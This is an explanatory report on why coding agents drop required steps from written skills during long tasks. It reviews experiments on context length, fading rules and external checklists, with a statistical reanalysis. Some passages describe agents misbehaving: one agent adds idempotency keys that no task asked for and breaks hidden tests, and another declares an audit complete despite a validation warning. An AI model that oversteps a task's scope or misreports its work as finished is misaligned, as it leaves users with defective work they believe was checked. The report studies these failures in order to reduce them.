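# How AI agents lose required steps during long tasks, and whether external checklists help

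## What an agent skill is and what following it requires

A coding agent is a large language model that works on software by calling tools to read files, edit them and run commands, using each result to choose its next action. Developers often give the agent a written procedure for a recurring job, such as a code audit or a release, with steps to take and checks to apply. One common format is the agent skill, a folder of instructions that the agent opens when a task requires it. An agent can start following a skill and, several dozen actions later, skip a step without any error message. Researchers have studied the causes through controlled experiments, simulated chains of edits and records of real sessions. They have also tested remedies, including simply asking the agent to review its own work and giving it an itemised checklist from an external source.

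### The loop, the harness and the context window

A language model only produces text, so other software has to run the tools and decide what text the model receives. Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, *How Claude Code works*, calls this software an "agentic harness". Claude Code is one harness and OpenAI's Codex is another. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) uses "harness" in much the same way, for the runtime environment that hosts an agent's memory, skills and tool connections.

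An agent works in turns. The model requests a tool, and the harness runs it and returns the result. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* illustrates this with a request to fix the failing tests in auth.ts. In the first turn, the model runs the tests and gets three failures. In the second, it reads the source file and the test file. In the third, it edits the source and reruns the tests, and all three pass. In the fourth, it only reports the fix in a sentence of text, and the loop ends because the turn contains no tool request. So the model decides when the job is done, and unless somebody adds a check, nothing in the loop compares the finished work with the original request.

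An agent's trajectory is the recorded sequence of its actions and their results. The trajectory in the auth.ts example would fit on a page. A larger job can take dozens of tool calls over many turns, which makes its trajectory longer.

The context window is the text a model can take into account at one time. It is measured in tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of one. The window holds the system's standing instructions, the user's request, the conversation so far, the files the agent has read and the output of its commands. It does not reset between turns, and Anthropic notes that one big file or a command with long output can add thousands of tokens in a single turn. When the window is nearly full, the harness replaces older material with a summary, which is called compaction, and instructions can be lost.

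### What a skill contains and how an agent opens it

Anthropic described the agent skill format in *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) and released it as an open standard that December. The only file a skill must have is SKILL.md, which begins with a short header giving the skill's name and description, followed by the instructions in ordinary formatted text. Agent Skills' *Specification* also allows scripts, reference documents and templates in the same folder. Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills* advises users to write a skill when they keep pasting the same checklist or multi-step procedure into the chat.

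According to Zhou and colleagues, one reason to write a procedure down is that a model without written instructions tends to work out a long procedure afresh each time, with varying results. A skill should reduce that variation, but only while the agent keeps following it.

In *From Registry to Repository*, Gao, Baltes and colleagues (2026) collected 18,463 skills from skills.sh, a public registry, and 23,199 from the GitHub repositories of individual projects. Most are short. Among the software-engineering skills, the median SKILL.md has 1,678 tokens in the registry and 1,114 in the project repositories, which is a couple of printed pages.

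They then coded the contents of 180 skills by hand. Every skill defined its scope and when to use it. A sequence of steps appeared in 68%, usually numbered and often with branches for different situations. Instructions on the form of the output appeared in 50%, and prohibitions in 45%. Only 33% included checks on the finished output, although half included advice on handling failures along the way. The sample took ten skills from each of 18 areas of software engineering, regardless of the area's size, so these figures show how common each kind of content is across areas rather than among skills in general.

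Skills also get longer with use. Gao and colleagues compared the first and last versions of 256 skills from project repositories and found about six additions for every removal. Across all the edits they categorized, developers mainly added verification steps, constraints and recommendations. An agent following a well-maintained skill therefore tends to have more to comply with than one following the first draft.

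Some skills in use set strict requirements. *Using skills to accelerate OSS maintenance* (Sera, 2026) describes the skills that Codex uses in two of OpenAI's open-source repositories. In the JavaScript repository, the skill for verifying code changes requires six commands in an exact order, starting with installation and ending with the tests. Under a companion rule, Codex may not mark the work complete until the verification passes.

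Under what Anthropic calls progressive disclosure, an agent sees only the name and description of each installed skill at the start of a session. It opens the full SKILL.md when it judges the skill relevant to the task. Agent Skills' *How to add skills support to your agent*, a guide for harness developers, gives the length of the name and description as 50 to 100 tokens per skill and recommends fewer than 5,000 for the full instructions. Supporting files form a third level, which the agent opens one at a time as the instructions refer to them. For example, Anthropic describes a skill for PDF documents that keeps its instructions for filling in forms in a separate file, so that they don't take up context when the agent has no form to fill in.

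According to Agent Skills, most harnesses let the model decide whether to open a skill and do no keyword matching, though a user can also call a skill by name. The model's decision therefore depends heavily on the skill's description. Sera contrasts a vague description, which states only that the skill runs the mandatory verification, with the one in use, which also lists the kinds of change that should trigger it. He advises maintainers whose skills open unreliably to fix the description before adding more code.

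### An audit skill in four stages

The following audit skill is an invention for illustration. Its SKILL.md contains five requirements, a requirement being one thing that the agent must do or must not do and whose fulfilment somebody can check:

1. Open every file in scope.
2. Cite a line for each finding.
3. Change no source file.
4. Fill every field of the report.
5. Re-run the validation script after the last edit to the report.

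Suppose a user asks an agent to audit the forty files in a payments module. Four things must happen before the user has a compliant report.

The agent has to find the skill. If its description reads "audits source code" and the user has asked for "a look at how we handle refunds", the agent may never open the file. It would then miss every requirement in the file, but not because of a failure of memory or attention.

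Next, the text has to be in the context window. The trajectory usually shows whether it is, because it contains the tool call that read SKILL.md. But if the skill's author listed the report's fields in a separate document, the agent can open SKILL.md and never see them. In Gao and colleagues' collection, 31% of registry skills and 17% of project skills have a folder of reference documents. Anyone who calls a requirement lost should first confirm that the sentence containing it reached the model and was still in the context window when it was needed.

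Then the agent has to act on each requirement. It might open 37 of the forty files and start writing, or open all forty and report eleven findings, two of them without a line number. Both are examples of a "lost requirement", meaning one that was in context but that the work does not reflect. The five requirements differ in when and how often the agent must act on them. It has to repeat the small step of opening a file forty times. The ban on changing source files applies at every turn, and a single edit breaks it. Re-running the validation comes at the very end, when the most other text has accumulated since the agent read the skill. If the forty files average 3,000 tokens each, a SKILL.md of the median registry length makes up about 1.4% of the combined text of the skill and the files.

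Finally, the finished output must still satisfy the requirements. An agent can meet a requirement and then undo it. For example, it might cite a line for all eleven findings, decide that the report is too long, and drop a citation while merging two findings. Damage that the agent introduces while editing its output is called editing drift. The fifth requirement guards against it, because a successful validation applies only to the version of the report that the script checked.

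An agent that meets four of the five requirements has a requirement coverage of 80%, but its run still fails. The percentage depends on how finely the skill is divided. The agent that opened 37 of 40 files fails the first requirement if it counts as one item, but scores 92.5% on it if each file counts separately. Two studies can therefore report quite different coverage for the same behaviour just because they divide the skill differently.

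Finding a skill and following it are separate problems, and researchers have used recorded trajectories to measure how often agents do each. A better description may fix the first problem, but it doesn't help when an agent reads the ban on editing source files and edits one an hour later. This report is about failures of the second kind, which happen after the agent has loaded the skill's text.

### Instructions, checks by a model and checks by a program

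An instruction is text in the context window that makes some of the model's actions more likely and others less likely. Nothing in the software forces the model to follow it. This is true even of a firmly worded instruction, such as "Change no source file" in a SKILL.md.

A model can check output by reading it against a criterion and giving a verdict. This kind of check can assess meaning, such as whether the cited line shows the defect that the report describes, but it can also be wrong or give different verdicts on the same text at different times. Anthropic's *Getting started with loops* advises users to make such checks as quantitative as possible, because this makes it easier for the model to verify its own work. By that standard, "Each of the eleven findings has a line number" is a better item than "the findings are well supported", although it covers less of what the user cares about.

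A check by a program is fixed code, so it gives the same answer each time for the same input and tests only what its author thought to write down. Sera therefore divides the work in the OpenAI repositories so that the model handles interpretation and comparison, and scripts handle repeated mechanical work. He also notes that when Codex tests the repositories' example programs, a successful exit code does not show that an example did what it was meant to do. So for every successful example, not just a sample, the skill has Codex read the source, infer the intended behaviour and compare it with the log. An agent could lose the requirement to check every example in the same way that it could lose "open every file in scope".

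For the invented audit skill, the work divides roughly as follows.

| Requirement | What a program can establish | What is left to a model or a person |
|---|---|---|
| Open every file in scope | Whether the trajectory has a read action for each file on the list | Whether the list is right, and whether the agent used what it read |
| Cite a line for each finding | Whether each finding has a line number that exists | Whether the line supports the finding |
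| Change no source file | Whether the files are identical before and after | Very little |
| Fill every field of the report | Whether any field is empty | Whether the entries mean anything |
| Re-run validation after the last edit | Whether the last validation comes after the last edit in the trajectory | Very little |

The evidence for the first and last of the five is in the trajectory. Even a careful reviewer who receives only the finished report cannot tell whether the agent opened all forty files.

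What triggers a check also matters. The six verification commands are programs, but unless an automated job on a server also runs them, they run only if the model requests them. AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions for the whole repository, is more text for the model to read, so Sera's claim that it makes the definition of "verified" enforceable is a strong one. A hook, by contrast, is code that the harness itself runs at a fixed point, such as before each tool call or when the agent finishes. Anthropic notes that hooks operate outside the context window and can block an action. A hook that rejects every edit outside the report's own folder would enforce the third requirement without relying on the model, provided that it also catches shell commands that write to files.

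Most final checks in skills have no such backing. Anthropic's *The Complete Guide to Building Skill for Claude* lists "quality checklists before finalizing" among the common techniques for skills that produce documents. Such a checklist is in the same SKILL.md as the steps it is supposed to protect, so the agent reads it along with those steps but has to carry it out last. If the agent skips the checklist, it has missed another required step. If it goes through the checklist but overlooks a missing citation, that is failed checking, and the trajectory will show a completed review even though the report is still defective.

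## A controlled experiment with a code-audit skill

*How Agent Skills Fail under Long Contexts* (July 2026) tested an audit much like the invented one of the payments module. The researchers took an audit workflow from production and varied the text around the task, keeping the task and the grading fixed. Codex, running the small model gpt-5.4-mini, passed eight of ten runs with little surrounding text and three of ten with a lot. The researchers also compared two ways of checking the work. All ten runs passed with a detailed external checklist, but only five of ten passed with a generic self-check, which tells the agent to review its work without listing what to verify.

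These figures come from the study's abstract, which doesn't define a passing run, describe the checklist or give the number of failures of each kind. Those details would help in interpreting the counts.

### The task and the text around it

The audit was white-box, meaning the auditor can read the source code and doesn't have to infer faults from the program's behaviour. The researchers applied the same 24 checks to each run's artifact, the file or files the agent hands over. In the payments example, one check might be whether each of the eleven findings has a line number.

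The context was 10,991 characters long in the clean condition and 299,140 characters long, about 27 times as much, in the two long conditions. At roughly four characters per token, that is a rise from under 3,000 tokens to about 75,000. One long condition used text relevant to the audit, and the other used irrelevant text of equal length. The irrelevant text is a useful control because relevant text can make the audit harder for reasons other than length. For example, it might contain a second refund routine that looks like the one under audit, or an old report in a different format. Codex passed three of ten runs in each long condition.

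Requirement coverage stayed above 92% in both, so the typical long run met most of the skill's requirements. The researchers also tried a second task, and every clean and long run passed it. They concluded that their evidence doesn't support a universal length at which agents start to fail.

Two tasks give limited support for conclusions about audits in general. *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing* (2026) collected 83 publicly available skills for auditing smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain, and found them "mostly lightweight but heterogeneous in design". An agent may meet every requirement of a skill that has five short ones but miss some in a skill that has 24, even in the same context.

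### Where a failure first becomes visible

The researchers sorted failures into four classes by when each first became visible: lost requirements, editing drift, failed checking, and evaluator or runtime failures that the agent did not cause. The abstract names these classes without defining them, but the payments audit can illustrate their plain meaning.

Two findings lacked line numbers from the first draft, so they count as a lost requirement. The citation that disappeared when the agent merged two findings is an example of editing drift, and comparing the drafts from before and after the merge reveals the edit that removed it. Drift is easier to tell from poor checking when the skill states when to check again. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026) recommends that skills specify which changes invalidate earlier checks. If the payments skill required a new citation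 check after every merge, an agent that merged two findings and skipped the check would have both damaged the report and lost a requirement.

Suppose the validation script prints a warning that finding seven has an empty severity field, and the agent then announces that the audit is complete. A reviewer who sees only the warning and the announcement would classify the defect as failed checking, while one who had also read the draft, where the field was already empty, would classify it as a lost requirement. The classification therefore depends partly on which intermediate versions someone kept and read.

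The last class covers runs that failed even though the agent followed the skill. The agent's report might cite "refunds.py, line 212" when the grading script accepts only "refunds.py:212", or the machine might shut down before the agent can save the file. Such failures could affect the comparison of clean and long contexts, because a longer run is more likely to time out. If the researchers counted timeouts as failed runs, some of the drop from eight passes to three may have had nothing to do with following the skill. *How Effectively Do Security Skills Guide Coding Agents in Vulnerability Detection* (2026), which covers audits of the Linux kernel, instead distinguishes faults in the agent's execution from limitations of the skill.

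None of the four classes identifies a cause. Suppose that at turn 12 the agent writes a plan that includes "cite lines for the serious findings", although SKILL.md requires a line for every finding. At turn 60 it drafts the report and gives no line for two minor findings. At turn 75 it checks the draft against its plan and finds nothing wrong. The defect first appears at turn 60 as a lost requirement, but it would look like failed checking if only the final check had been recorded. Either way, the cause is the incorrect instruction in the plan from turn 12. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a synthesis of research on agent failures, describes this as a general pattern. Once an agent has committed to a wrong intermediate state deep in a long trajectory, most current systems have little ability to detect the mistake and go back, so it affects the rest of the work.

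To test whether the plan caused the missing citations, a researcher would have to restart the run from turn 12 more than once with the plan corrected and see whether the citations came back. A single restart could succeed or fail by luck. Even without this test, the four classes can help in deciding where to put a check.

### How a run can meet 92% of its requirements and fail

Few runs pass despite high coverage because the chance of failing at least one check grows with the number of checks. Suppose a run passes only if all 24 checks pass, and each check passes independently with the same probability. The probability of a passing run is then the per-check probability raised to the 24th power. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives the same rule for chains of reasoning steps. If each of N independent steps fails with probability ε, the chain succeeds with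 probability (1 − ε)^N.

With 24 checks, an agent that is 99% reliable on each check passes about 79% of runs. At 95% reliability it passes 29%, and at 92% it passes 13.5%. A drop in per-check reliability from about 99.1% to 95.1% would therefore be enough to cut the pass rate from 80% to 30%. That drop adds about one missed item per report, which a reader could easily overlook.

The abstract doesn't state that a run had to pass all 24 checks to succeed, although its remark that "a few omissions can invalidate an otherwise complete artifact" fits such a rule. If that was the rule, and coverage means the share of checks passed across a condition's ten runs, then coverage above 92% allows at most 19 failed checks out of 240, and seven failed runs require at least seven. Coverage in each long condition would then be between 92% and 97%, and the average failed run would have missed between one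 and about three checks.

The assumption of independence matters a great deal here. With 92% coverage, anywhere from zero to nine of the ten runs could pass. None would pass if the nineteen failed checks were spread so that every run missed one or two, and nine would pass if all the failures fell in a single run.

Experiments with simpler instructions give some idea of how far independence holds. *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) tested models on writing tasks with up to ten compatible instructions, each of which a program could verify. The researchers predicted how often a model would follow all ten by multiplying its success rates on the individual instructions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the prediction was off by an average of 0.34 when they had measured those rates with one instruction at a time, but by only 0.02 when they had measured them with all ten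 present. Adding instructions lowered the success rate on each, sometimes drastically, but multiplying the lowered rates still predicted the combined result well. In a coding test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept to a maximum line length 97% of the time when that was the only style rule and 2% of the time when there were five others. These are older models producing one answer at a time, and the researchers left multi-step procedures to future work.

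Some instructions also interfere directly with each other. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (Anand and Chattaraj, 2026) describes a response in which GPT-5-mini obeyed an instruction to output JSON, a rigid data format, and so broke four of the other seven instructions. Among pairs of instructions that a model could in principle satisfy together, the paper estimates that about 12% failed together significantly more often than their separate failure rates predict. That estimate is rough, since the confidence interval printed beside it ends at 11.6%. An audit skill that prescribes a fixed report template could create a similar conflict, with one formatting decision causing several failed checks.

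A run can reach 100% coverage and still fail. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (Qin, Yin and Wang, 2026) scored three runs of a sales-analysis task that had all failed the official test. The runs satisfied three, five and nine of the nine checklist items. In the third, the execution log supported every item, but the official test rejected the saved file. A team that tracked only coverage would count that run as perfect, and a team that tracked only passes would not distinguish it from the run that met three items.

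### What ten runs per condition can establish

The study's p-values come from Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts and is easy to reproduce. In the comparison of clean and long contexts, eleven of the twenty runs passed, eight clean and three long. If context made no difference, any eleven of the twenty would be equally likely to be the ones that passed. There are 167,960 ways to choose eleven runs from twenty. In 5,860 of them, eight or more of the eleven are clean runs, and in another 5,860, eight or more are long runs. Together these are 6.98% of the total, which gives the reported p-value of 0.0698. Both long conditions had three passes, so the same p-value applies to each.

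For the checklist, 15 of 20 runs passed, and there are 15,504 ways to choose which 15 passed. Of these, 504 split the passes at least as unevenly as 10 to 5, in either direction, which gives p = 0.0325.

The raw counts also give a range for each true pass rate. An exact 95% confidence interval excludes only the rates at which the observed count, or a more extreme one in the same direction, would have less than a 2.5% chance of occurring.

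| Condition | Runs passed | Exact 95% interval for the true pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clean context, 10,991 characters | 8 of 10 | 44% to 97% |
| Relevant text, 299,140 characters | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Irrelevant text, 299,140 characters | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Detailed external checklist | 10 of 10 | 69% to 100% |
| Generic self-check | 5 of 10 | 19% to 81% |

The perfect score calls for the most caution because it comes from only ten runs. An agent with a true pass rate of 69% would pass all ten about one time in forty, so the result doesn't rule out that an agent using the checklist would fail nearly a third of the time.

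One different outcome in each comparison would have reversed which result fell below the customary 0.05 threshold. With nine clean passes instead of eight, the p-value for the context result would have been 0.020. With nine checklist passes instead of ten, the p-value for the checklist result would have risen to 0.14. It therefore makes little sense to treat the checklist result as established and the context result as a mere trend.

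Running several tests also raises the chance that at least one gives a low p-value by accident. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests. There are three tests here, the two comparisons with the clean context and the checklist comparison, so the threshold drops from 0.05 to 0.0167. The checklist comparison's p-value of 0.0325 is above that. The researchers wouldn't need the correction if they had named the checklist comparison in advance as their main test, but the abstract doesn't indicate a main test.

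The context comparison did not reach p < 0.05, but this is only weak evidence against an effect. Even if the true pass rates were 80% and 30%, an experiment with ten runs per condition would produce a p-value below 0.05 only about 43% of the time. About twenty runs per condition would raise that to roughly 80%. Detecting a smaller effect would take far more runs. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) compared ways of supplying standing instructions across 288 runs of Claude Code and Codex on 17 tasks and found no measurable effect on correctness.

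### The checklist's detail and its source

Ten runs passed with the detailed external checklist and five with the generic self-check. This is the most encouraging result in the study, but the two conditions differ in more than one way. In the payments audit, a generic self-check might be "review your report before you finish". A detailed external checklist might have the agent confirm that each of findings one to eleven has a file and a line number, that every severity field is filled in, and that the validation script ran after the last edit. The checklist is more specific, and it also doesn't depend on what the agent remembers. Either difference could explain the five extra passes.

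If the checklist helps because it is detailed, the agent could perhaps reread SKILL.md near the end of the job, write its own itemised list and do just as well. If it helps because it comes from outside the agent, a list that the agent writes for itself might omit the same requirements it had already lost. Testing these explanations separately would take at least one more condition, in which the agent writes its own detailed list.

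Some evidence suggests that a checklist's level of detail matters even when its source stays the same. Qin and colleagues had one model judge recorded runs with different checklists, all supplied from outside. They measured how well the scores separated passing from failing runs, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Lists written for the specific task reached 0.689, compared with 0.613 for a fixed list of five general questions, though the two figures come from somewhat different sets of runs. The results make it plausible that a specific list finds more defects, but they don't show that an agent given such a list will fix those defects, because the judge only scored finished work.

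The checklist may also have named the same items the researchers used to grade the runs. The checklist condition would then measure whether an agent can work through a copy of the marking scheme shortly before submitting its report. That is legitimate if the marking scheme and the skill contain the same requirements, since a company that writes an audit skill knows its requirements in advance and can give the agent a list of them. But the result wouldn't show how well agents catch defects that nobody thought to list. A fairer test of general care would put 16 of the 24 checks on the checklist and measure how agents did on the other eight.

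*Agent Skill Evolution* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addressed a similar problem when testing whether adding a rule to a skill makes models follow it. The study graded single answers by searching for the command or file path named in the rule, so a model could score by repeating a string it had just read. Controls showed that stating the rule raised compliance more than naming the string alone did. In the audit study, the equivalent control would be a list that mentions line numbers, severity fields and validation without saying what the agent must do about them.

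It is also unclear which context the two checking conditions used. If they used one of the long contexts, the natural baseline is the three passes in ten without an added check. The checklist's ten passes against three would give p = 0.003, a much stronger result than the published comparison, while the self-check's five against three would be indistinguishable from chance. If they used the clean context, the baseline is eight passes in ten. The checklist would then have added two passes, and the generic self-check would have done worse than no added check.

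### Length, the second task and newer models

The equal scores for relevant and irrelevant text suggest that the amount of text lowered the pass rate. If relevant text had lowered it by distracting the agent or contradicting the skill, irrelevant text should have done less harm. But with only ten runs per condition, two scores of three are compatible with a true difference of about 36 percentage points in either direction. Combining the long conditions gives six passes in twenty, against eight in ten (p = 0.019). This is stronger evidence that something about the long contexts lowered the pass rate, but it depends on combining the conditions after seeing that their scores matched.

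Even if length does have an effect, it could work in several ways. *LOCA-bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents whose context grows as they work, reports that agents frequently forget earlier instructions, and that they explore less and act more conservatively as the context gets longer. In the payments audit, an agent that forgot the line-number rule and an agent that stopped reading after 37 files could both deliver a report that failed its checks, but a reminder of the rule would help only the first agent.

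The model also may not have read all 299,140 characters. The researchers note that coding-agent scaffolds, or harnesses, may help by selecting a smaller working set, though they don't eliminate failures. If Codex received some of the text as files and opened only part of it, the model had a shorter context but also had to find the right files. Some harness designs reduce the working set deliberately. *Subagents vs Agent Skills* (2026) proposes that a second agent carry out the skill in its own context and return only its final output, so that the main agent has less text to reason over.

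The agent passed every run of the second task, so not every task fails at this length. Length may still have affected that task, because a decline that causes failures on a harder task can go unnoticed on an easier one. Suppose the second task also had 24 checks, and the long context lowered the reliability of each from nearly 100% to 99.5%. The pass rate would fall to 89%, but there would still be about a 30% chance that all ten runs passed.

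The experiment tested only two lengths, so it can't show whether performance falls gradually or drops at some point in between. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends testing the same tasks at several context sizes around the agent's working range, with repeated independent runs at each size, and rejecting any threshold based on a single passing run. The audit study used a fixed task and repeated runs but didn't test intermediate sizes.

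As of early October 2026, there appears to be no published replication on a newer or larger model. The closest later evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who studied 21 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sixteen of the 21 were open models with at most 32 billion parameters. Across those 16, adding a rule to a skill raised compliance in a single answer by an average of 41 percentage points. When agents had to carry out the work and decide whether to open the skill, they kept about half of the gain they showed with the skill already loaded. This indicates that part of a written rule's effect is lost between having the rule available and acting on it. The study doesn't measure whether a longer context makes a complete audit fail.

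A stronger model would probably make the effect harder to detect, even if it still existed. If per-check reliability fell from 99.9% in a clean context to 99.5% in a long one, the share of runs that passed all 24 checks would fall from about 98% to 89%. A company running thousands of audits would notice the extra failures, but an experiment would need well over a hundred runs per condition to detect the difference reliably.

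## Experiments on rules that remain in the context but stop being applied

The audit experiment compared finished reports, so it couldn't show when in a run Codex stopped applying a requirement. Showing this requires a rule that applies many times in one session and leaves evidence each time. McMillan (2026) used such a rule in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, instructing Claude Code through a configuration file to begin the body of every function it wrote or changed with the comment "// @tracked". A program then checked each function. On average, the agent became less likely to add the comment as a session went on. The rule was probably still in its context, because the median session lasted only 14 turns.

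### One trivial rule in 1,650 sessions

The file in this experiment was CLAUDE.md, which Claude Code loads at the start of every session, whereas the agent has to decide to open a skill. The 1,650 sessions produced 16,050 functions in two TypeScript codebases, mostly with the model Sonnet 4.6. The five tasks ranged from adding a single endpoint to building an analytics dashboard.

In sessions without the file, none of 1,669 functions had the comment, so the agent added it in other sessions because of the rule. With the file, compliance in the main codebase was usually between 60% and 70%, even though adding the comment takes no judgement. The agent explicitly acknowledged the rule in one in ten sessions, and 28% of functions in those sessions still lacked the comment.

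McMillan varied four features of the configuration:

| Feature | Versions compared | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| File size | 25, 100, 250 and 500 lines | 60%, 65%, 68%, 64% |
| Position of the rule in a 250-line file | Five positions from top to bottom | 68%, 63%, 64%, 64%, 62% |
| Number of files | One, two and four | 68%, 68%, 62% |
| Contradicting rule in a second file | Absent and present | 64%, 64% |

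None of these differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The last row is surprising because the second file prohibited such comments inside function bodies.

The evidence for no effect is stronger for file size and the contradicting rule than for position and number of files. In a Bayesian analysis, the data were about 10 times more probable if file size had no effect than if it had one, and the same ratio was about 19 for the contradicting rule. For position and number of files, the experiment rules out only effects larger than about six percentage points. Even the longest file was far shorter than the audit experiment's long contexts (a 250-line file is two to three thousand tokens), so these results don't contradict the lower pass rate there.

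### The decline from one function to the next

The largest effect appeared within sessions, where each additional function the agent generated was associated with 5.6% lower odds of compliance (odds ratio 0.944). Odds are the probability of compliance divided by the probability of noncompliance, so a 5.6% drop in odds lowers the probability of compliance by less than 5.6 percentage points.

Suppose an agent has a 70% chance of adding the comment to its next function. The odds are 70 to 30, or 2.33. Multiplying them by 0.944 for each of the next ten functions gives odds of 1.31, or a probability of about 57%.

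That average combines three tasks with very different slopes. (The other two tasks needed only one or two functions per session, too few to measure a trend.) The last column below repeats the calculation for each task, again starting from 70%.

| Task | Compliance over all functions | Odds ratio per further function | 70% after ten more functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a login system | 72.7% | 1.005, not distinguishable from 1 | 71% |
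| Refactor an existing sidebar | 45.1% | 0.955 | 60% |
| Build an analytics dashboard | 71.3% | 0.831 | 27% |

Much of the loss in compliance came early, rather than by a constant amount at each step. Two-thirds of the sessions with the file in the main codebase had at least one function without the comment, and in those sessions the first miss typically came at the fourth function. After that miss, the agent still added the comment 55% of the time.

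Page and layout files also made up more of the work late in a session. Compliance in these files stayed high throughout, which partly hid the decline in other files. In the dashboard task, compliance in component files fell from 98% in the first three functions to 66% in the fourth to fifteenth and 14% after that. In the login task, it fell from 90% to 55%, then rose to 84%.

McMillan found the pattern while inspecting the data and calls for independent replication. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since the p-value is around 10⁻⁴⁹ and compliance also declined on the second codebase and with the model Opus 4.6. The bigger problem is that the order of the functions wasn't randomized. Later functions differed from earlier ones in size and in how many were single-line, and the agent may skip the comment in a one-line helper regardless of its position. Each session also had only one user request,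 so the results don't cover long exchanges in which the user keeps adding requests.

### Eight formatting rules over 25 turns

Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, tested longer conversations and more rules. In each trial, a model helped to debug a web application with a failing cache connection. At turn 2 it read a policy file containing eight formatting rules, much as an agent would read a SKILL.md and then move on to the work. Three of the rules, which Gamage calls commission constraints, required every response to open with "STATUS:", include an incident number and end with a tag. The other five, called omission constraints, banned bullet points, headers, code blocks, the first person and the word "however".

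The user asked for a written summary of the incident at turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25, and a program checked that one response against all eight rules. The study included 4,416 trials on 12 models in March and April 2026, usually 30 for each combination of model, turn and experimental arm. One arm had only the three tools needed for the debugging. A second added about 10,000 tokens describing 20 cloud-infrastructure tools, and a third added neutral tool descriptions of similar length.

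In the arm without added tools, the share of Mistral Large 3's summaries without bullet points fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25, while every summary at every depth had the incident number. For Qwen 3.5, the share without bullet points fell from 60% to 10%. Nemotron 120B's results varied without a steady trend, and Gemma 4 31B followed all the rules in that arm at every depth. The study recorded results for individual rules for only these four of the 12 models.

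The paper's title is much broader than these results. By turn 25, Mistral's compliance had fallen to 53% for the code-block ban and 87% for the header ban, but the model never used "however" at that depth and rarely used the first person. In the arm without added tools, Qwen's and Nemotron's compliance stayed at or above 90% for every prohibition except the one on bullet points. The bullet rule may have been unusually hard to keep, since a detailed incident summary lends itself to a bulleted list. Compliance was also poor for one required element, the closing tag, which Qwen included in fewer than half of its summaries at every depth.

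According to the abstract, re-stating the rules in time restores compliance. A reminder may well help, but the paper reports no trial of one, so it doesn't show how much. It recommends giving the reminder before compliance with the bullet rule falls below 50%, which it estimates happens at turn 10.6 for Mistral (95% interval 5.0 to 16.7) and turn 7.1 for Qwen. For Qwen, that schedule would be too slow in a conversation with many tools, because with the 20 cloud tools added, compliance was already down to 10% at turn 5.

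### A rules file across three coding steps

As part of an experiment in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) tested whether agents follow rules less over successive coding steps. Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenCode worked on small repositories, each with a three-step task. Each run had either no rules file, a 278-word file of security and coding rules, or a neutral file of about the same length. Automated checkers looked for violations such as comparing money values with floating-point arithmetic.

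The share of steps that added no new checker flag was:

| Arm | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No file | 93% | 91% | 85% |
| Rules file | 89% | 85% | 90% |
| Neutral file | 87% | 84% | 80% |

Agents with the rules file wrote code that was about as clean at the third step as at the first. Dhuri's planned test instead measured new flags per 100 added lines. This rate rose by 2.18 between the first and third steps, but the result was inconclusive (95% interval −0.08 to 4.96).

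These figures provide little evidence for or against fading. Dhuri read the 31 flags in the finished code without knowing which arm each came from and found that all of them were false alarms, so the percentages mostly measure how often clean code triggered a checker. Codex also produced a separate session log for each step, which suggests that it started each step with a fresh context and loaded the rules again. If so, the design couldn't detect a rule fading within one context. Dhuri had planned another arm that restated the rules at every step for any agent whose flags rose enough. Claude Code and Codex both met that condition, but the arm never ran.

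The file's clearest effect came from a rule that one agent applied too widely. The rule was to require an idempotency key, an identifier that lets a server recognize a repeated request, for any operation that a client might retry. Another rule was to implement exactly what each task specified. Codex added the key to operations whose task descriptions didn't mention it. The study's hidden tests never sent a key, and Codex passed 99.0% of them without the rules file but only 67.7% with it. The other three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 percentage points. In four repositories, Codex added the key at the first step, and the problem remained in the next two steps. A check for the key alone would have recorded perfect adherence in those repositories.

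### Splitting a skill so that the agent returns to it

If a rule loses influence after the agent reads it, one remedy is to have the agent read it closer to when the rule is needed. Skills with separate reference files allow this. *SkillJuror* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared two layouts of the same skills on 82 tasks. The flat layout put all the instructions in one SKILL.md. The split layout had a short SKILL.md that told the agent which supporting file to open and when. Automated checks and a review by a language model confirmed that both versions contained the same instructions. Codex with GPT-5.4 attempted each task five times per layout, for a total of 410 trials per layout.

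Agents with the split layout consulted the skill later in the run. The last third of the trajectory contained 15.5% of their skill-related steps, compared with 8.5% for the flat layout. The share of trials in which agents used the skill throughout the run rose from 20.7% with the flat layout to 48.4% with the split layout. Part of this increase occurs because an agent with a split skill has to open a file whenever it needs the details. An agent with a flat skill has the whole text in context after one read and can apply it later without another tool call, so that later use isn't counted.

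Outcomes improved slightly, if at all. The agent passed 189 trials with the split layout and 172 with the flat layout, a gain of 4.1 percentage points with a 95% margin of error of 6.0 points. It did better with the split layout on 23 tasks, worse on 15 and the same on 44. Without any skill, it passed 119 trials, so having the instructions mattered far more than their layout.

Results on individual tasks changed greatly in both directions. In one task, the agent had to reproduce a machine-learning method from a paper. The short SKILL.md led it to a reference file on the method, and it then worked with a unit test that gave immediate feedback. Passes rose from none of five to all five. In another task, indexing a video tutorial, the agent got sidetracked repairing file paths and debugging slow speech recognition, and passes fell from five to two. Chen and colleagues suggest the flat layout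 for tasks with strict numerical limits or output formats, because an agent may miss a constraint when they are spread across several files. Many audit skills have strict output formats, so an author who splits one might keep the list of required report fields in SKILL.md.

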